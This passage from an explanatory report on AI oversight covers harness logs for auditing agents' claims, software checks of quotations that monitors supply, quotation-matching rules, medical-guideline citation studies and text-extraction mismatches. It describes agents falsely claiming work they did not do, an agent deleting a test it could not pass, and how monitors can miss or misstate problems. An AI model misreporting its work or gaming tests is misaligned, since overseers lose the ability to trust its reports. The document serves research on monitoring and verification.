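| The right customer got the refund, but the report has a slip | 58214407 | 58214470 |
| A stranger got the refund, and the report gives the number used | 58214470 | 58214470 |
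| Nobody got a refund, and the report is false | No call | 58214470 |
| A stranger got the refund, but the model copied the original number into the report | 58214470 | 58214407 |

The first three cases produce the same report. In one the only fault is a typing error, in another the shop paid the wrong person, and in the third the agent claimed work it didn't do. The last case may be the most dangerous, because the report looks right. An auditor who sees only the reports can't tell these cases apart or count how often each happens.

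An agent can miscopy or misreport an entry in its own log just as it can in a final report. These errors can also spread, because agents that resume a long task often rely on notes from earlier sessions. In the to-do case, the agent had to correct the total both in the conversation and in a file that stored the project's status. If the user had not questioned the number, a later agent might have taken it as fact.

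Logs written automatically by the harness make it possible to tell all four cases apart. If the harness saves the tool's full result, the text shown to the model, and each call exactly as the model wrote it, a program can compare the order number at each stage. If the harness saves only the shortened output, nobody can later find out what the harness cut.

Zhang and colleagues used complete logs to locate agents' failures without a human or model judge. They reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and searched the logs for the right value, to see whether the agent had computed it, seen it and given it as the answer. In 5,009 runs, they also compared the new output with the stored report. The two were identical in 4,971 runs and differed only in the order of lines in the rest. Rerunning the simulations works because the simulator is deterministic. A database may give a different answer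 later, so the harness has to save its result at the time.

A complete list of calls still doesn't show whether each call was right. Trofimov and Novikov examined sessions in which an agent's code failed partway through and the agent tried again. A rule that looked for repeated calls in the log found 75% of the duplicated actions but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. Other harmful recoveries included deleting data and ordering the wrong product, which don't look suspicious unless you know what the user wanted. The researchers identified the harm by comparing the changes in the database with the task.

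Logs can't show why a model wrote something false. If a model reports 58214470 when its tool call contains 58214407, the log proves that the report is wrong, but a copying slip and a deliberate falsehood would leave the same text. A pattern across many sessions can help distinguish them. Copying slips should make the model look worse about as often as they make it look better, so errors that nearly always hide a failure would need another explanation.

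Some claims concern things that nobody recorded. Yang, He and colleagues started with 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had conceded or corrected. For 56 of them, the surviving records didn't show what state the work had been in, so the researchers couldn't determine exactly what was wrong with the claim.

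## Can overseers rely on quotations that a model supplies?

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, so an overseer doesn't have to trust the model to have copied it correctly. But this check doesn't show whether the quotation supports the model's claim, or whether the model left out something important. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions. Most quoted their sources almost perfectly, but even the best model fully supported only 78% of its claims.

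### Why overseers ask for quotations

Overseers use models to read other models' work because there is too much for people to read. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations because its staff couldn't feasibly read every transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a step-by-step procedure for this kind of review.

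Suppose a monitor reports that an agent deleted a test it couldn't pass. If checking this means reading a 500-message transcript, the monitor has saved the overseer little work. If the monitor also quotes the command that deleted the test, a program can find that command in a fraction of a second, and the overseer can then read the messages around it. Searching for a string takes no judgment, so the program can't repeat a mistake in the monitor's reasoning.

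The monitor still writes the quotation token by token, so it can correct a misspelling or lose its place in a repetitive log. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reviewing transcripts, can avoid this copying. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that the software can number the messages so that the reviewing model can refer to them by number. In an example from Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the reviewing model answers that the assistant refused a request in "[M2]", and the software turns this label into a reference that an overseer can follow to the original message.

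A model can still give the wrong message number, and the error is hard to notice if a message with that number exists. Some messages also run to thousands of tokens, so the overseer has to search for the relevant line. If the model gives a short quotation along with the number, a program can search that message for the quoted words and either locate the line or reject the reference if the words aren't there.

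### How accurately models quote medical guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this combination to test how well models support their answers. Their sources were four clinical guidelines, three from the American Heart Association and one from the American Diabetes Association. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions that could be answered from the guidelines, such as how to classify a patient's blood pressure. Another model chose the relevant sections for each question, and all 14 tested models received the same sections. Each had to write a short answer and follow every claim with a section's identifier and a quotation copied from that section.

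Software then looked for each quotation in the section that the model had named. It accepted three levels of match:

- An exact match agrees with the source in every character.
- A normalized match agrees after the software ignores capital letters, extra spaces and the style of quotation marks and dashes. The software also removes the guideline's reference markers, bullets and table markup.
- An elided match contains an ellipsis. The pieces of text that it separates must all appear in the section in the same order. The software ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

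The table shows eight of the models. The first four columns of figures are percentages of each model's quotations. The last column is the percentage of each model's claims that the accepted quotations fully supported.

| Model | Exact | Normalized | Elided | All accepted | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.1 |
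| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 75.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 78.8 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 24.9 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly. Claude Opus 5 copied all but a few of its 1,065 exactly, and those few differed only in formatting. Three smaller models did much worse. A program that accepted only exact matches would reject about a third of the Claude Haiku 4.5 quotations that passed a looser check.

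A quotation can be rejected even if the model copied the sentence perfectly, because naming the wrong section also makes it fail. But these match rates may be too optimistic for a monitor that quotes from an agent's transcripts. Guidelines are mostly ordinary prose, which models copy well, while transcripts may also contain repetitive logs and long identifiers.

### A report with twenty quotations

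Suppose a monitor copies each token with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent. A 40-token quotation is then exact about 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰). A report with 20 such quotations contains 800 copied tokens, and all of them are right only about 45% of the time (0.999⁸⁰⁰).

A rule that rejects any report with a faulty quotation would therefore throw out more than half of this monitor's reports, even if every finding in them was correct. Rejecting only the faulty quotations would discard about one quotation in 25.

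In the clinical study, 94.3% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact matches. At that rate, all the quotations in a report with 20 of them would be exact about 31% of the time. Claude Opus 5's rate was 99.5%, which would raise that figure to about 90%.

Software could also return each faulty quotation to the monitor for a second attempt. If the errors on the two attempts were independent, the share of reports in the example with every quotation exact would rise from 45% to 97%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a model that corrects a misspelling once is likely to correct it again.

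### Strict and loose matching

Some systems accept quotations that are only close to the source. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to select passages and copy them word for word. The models sometimes left out words or paraphrased. The researchers' software accepts a passage if adding, removing or replacing a limited number of tokens would make it match source text. The limit is 15% of the passage's length or ten tokens, whichever is smaller, so a 40-token quotation can have up to six differences.

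*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for earlier work that might undermine a research paper's claims to be new. When it finds some, a model must quote both papers. Software divides each quotation into pieces and counts a piece as found if at least 60% of its tokens match. It then computes

confidence = 0.7 × (average match of the pieces found) + 0.3 × (share of pieces found)

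and halves the result if the matches are too far apart in the source. A quotation passes if its confidence is above 0.6. If every piece matches at only 60%, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, so a quotation can pass with two fifths of its tokens wrong.

To see what each kind of rule lets through, suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Daily aspirin is not recommended for adults over 70 without heart disease."

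| What the model does to the sentence | Exact match only | Clinical study's three levels | 15% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "daily" for "Daily" | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Corrects a misspelled word in the source | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Writes "50" for "70" | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Leaves out "not" | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Replaces "not" with an ellipsis | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
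| Starts the quotation at "recommended" | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The first two changes are harmless, but exact matching rejects both. The other four could mislead a reader, and the 15% rule accepts them all. A program could allow small differences but require numbers and words like "not" to match. This would catch the third and fourth changes and could catch the fifth. No rule about matching characters can catch the last one, because every character in that quotation is correct.

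Loose matching is safer when software uses it only to find the passage. Amar and colleagues' software replaces the model's version with the matching words from the source, so a reader of the fourth example would see the "not" that the model left out. The model may still have based its conclusion on the wrong wording, so showing the reader the difference would also help.

Very short quotations are hard for any rule to check, because they can match by chance. According to Eve's *Quote Verification*, a help page for legal software, the software checks quotations against the documents in a case but skips those under 20 characters. Yet a quotation as short as "not guilty", which has ten characters, can matter a great deal in a legal document.

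The right response to a failed quotation depends on which mistake does more harm. If OpenNovelty can't verify the evidence against a claim, it changes its verdict from "can refute" to "cannot refute". Its developers accept that this will hide some true findings, because they consider a false accusation more harmful to a paper's authors. An overseer looking for sabotage may consider a missed finding worse, and would then have reason to reread the transcript after a failed quotation rather than dismiss the warning.

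### Altered quotations in court filings

Courts already face quotations that don't appear in the cited source. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, a plaintiff's motion quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that the decision doesn't contain that sentence. A quotation's absence from its source doesn't by itself show whether someone altered real wording or made the whole quotation up.

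Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. To test whether models can catch such errors, they collected 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. They altered quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as "resides within" for "falls within". They also planted nonexistent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers and false accounts of what a court had decided. Another 300 examples contained models' statements of what courts had held.

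The agent that found the most errors used GPT-5 and could search the web and a free legal database. It found 84.4% of the planted errors, including 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the false accounts and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one.

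A string search would catch all the altered quotations if it had the full text of the right decision, but the agents could not always get that text. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The free database also returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in the test. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds. Failing to find a quotation is therefore good evidence of an error only if the program searched a complete copy of the source.

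An overseer who holds a complete transcript is in a better position than these agents, because the monitor's quotations come from a known file and software can search all of it.

### What a verified quotation leaves unproved

In the clinical study, the main weakness was that quotations often did not fully support the claims they were cited for. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether each claim's accepted quotations supported all of it, part of it or none of it. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. Claude Opus 5 supplied an accepted quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them and partly supported nearly all the rest.

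In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation was an accurate copy and supported the dose and its purpose, but it didn't mention the 12th week. A reader who saw that the quotation had passed the check might assume that the timing was verified too.

Claude Opus 5 had often read evidence for such details without quoting it. When another model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Long sentences were part of the reason. Among claims with an accepted quotation, 59% of those under 25 words had full support, compared with 28% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, though, so sentence length doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models. Most models did better, by varying amounts, when told that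 their quotations must support every point in the sentence.

Writing a quotation beside a claim can also help a human author. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, required a word-for-word quotation for each of 15 claims about figures in published research. Five claims failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. This was a small check of one author's draft, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the result shows that careful writers can overstate sources they have read.

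Even when a quotation is accurate and relevant, the model can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Gozel asked Claude Opus 4.8 to score programs that merge overlapping or touching intervals. One program also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The model quoted the faulty line correctly, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

A quotation can also mislead by leaving out its context. Suppose a monitor quotes a command that deletes a database and reports that the agent ran it. The command may be in the transcript only because a user asked about it, the agent read it on a web page, or the agent considered it and decided against it. Searching only the agent's own messages would rule out the first two possibilities, and searching only its tool calls would rule out all three. Even a tool call doesn't show that the command worked, so the overseer also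 needs the harness's record of the result.

Checking quotations also can't show what the monitor left out. Twenty accurate quotations can come from 20 messages in a transcript of 500, and the worst thing the agent did may be in one of the other 480. A report that finds no problems may contain no quotations to check. Models are worse at noticing what is missing than what someone has added, as the section on comparing texts described. An overseer can estimate how often a monitor misses problems by planting known ones in some transcripts, much as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in briefs.

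Finally, the source itself may be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a medical guideline can be out of date, so a claim it fully supports can still be bad advice. Similarly, a quotation from an agent's final report proves that the agent wrote those words, but not that it did what they describe.

### When the extracted text differs from the page

A quotation can match the text that the model read and still differ from what a person sees in the document. Models usually read office documents through an extractor, a program that converts the file to plain text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compared the output of ten widely used extractors with what Word, Excel and PowerPoint display.

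One test spreadsheet had a cell that stored 1,000,000 but displayed $1,000, because its format showed amounts in thousands. Six of the seven extractors that could read spreadsheets output 1,000,000. If a model quoted that number, a program that checked the quotation against the extracted text would accept it, but a person who opened the spreadsheet would see $1,000.

Li also measured how often real files contain features that can cause such differences, in a sample of 2,229 files.

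| Feature | Share of files | Possible effect on a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed value differs from the stored one | 7% of spreadsheets | The checker accepts a number that the reader doesn't see |
| Hidden text | 7% of Word documents | The checker accepts words that the reader can't find |
| Speaker notes | 71% of presentations | The checker accepts words that aren't on the slide |
| Footer | 56% of Word documents | The checker rejects words that are on the page |

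The last problem arises because some extractors read only the main body of a document. If a model quoted a footer correctly from images of the pages, a program that checked the quotation against the extracted text would reject it.

Extraction can also change the order of the text. On a test slide with four text boxes in two rows, four of the five PowerPoint extractors output the boxes out of reading order. A quotation that runs from one box into the next could then join words that aren't next to each other on the slide. OpenNovelty's developers also warn that extraction from PDF files often garbles equations and symbols.

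Comparing a quotation with the extracted text is still the right way to check whether the model copied what it read. Someone also has to look at the page, slide or cell as the original program displays it to find out whether a person would have read the same thing.
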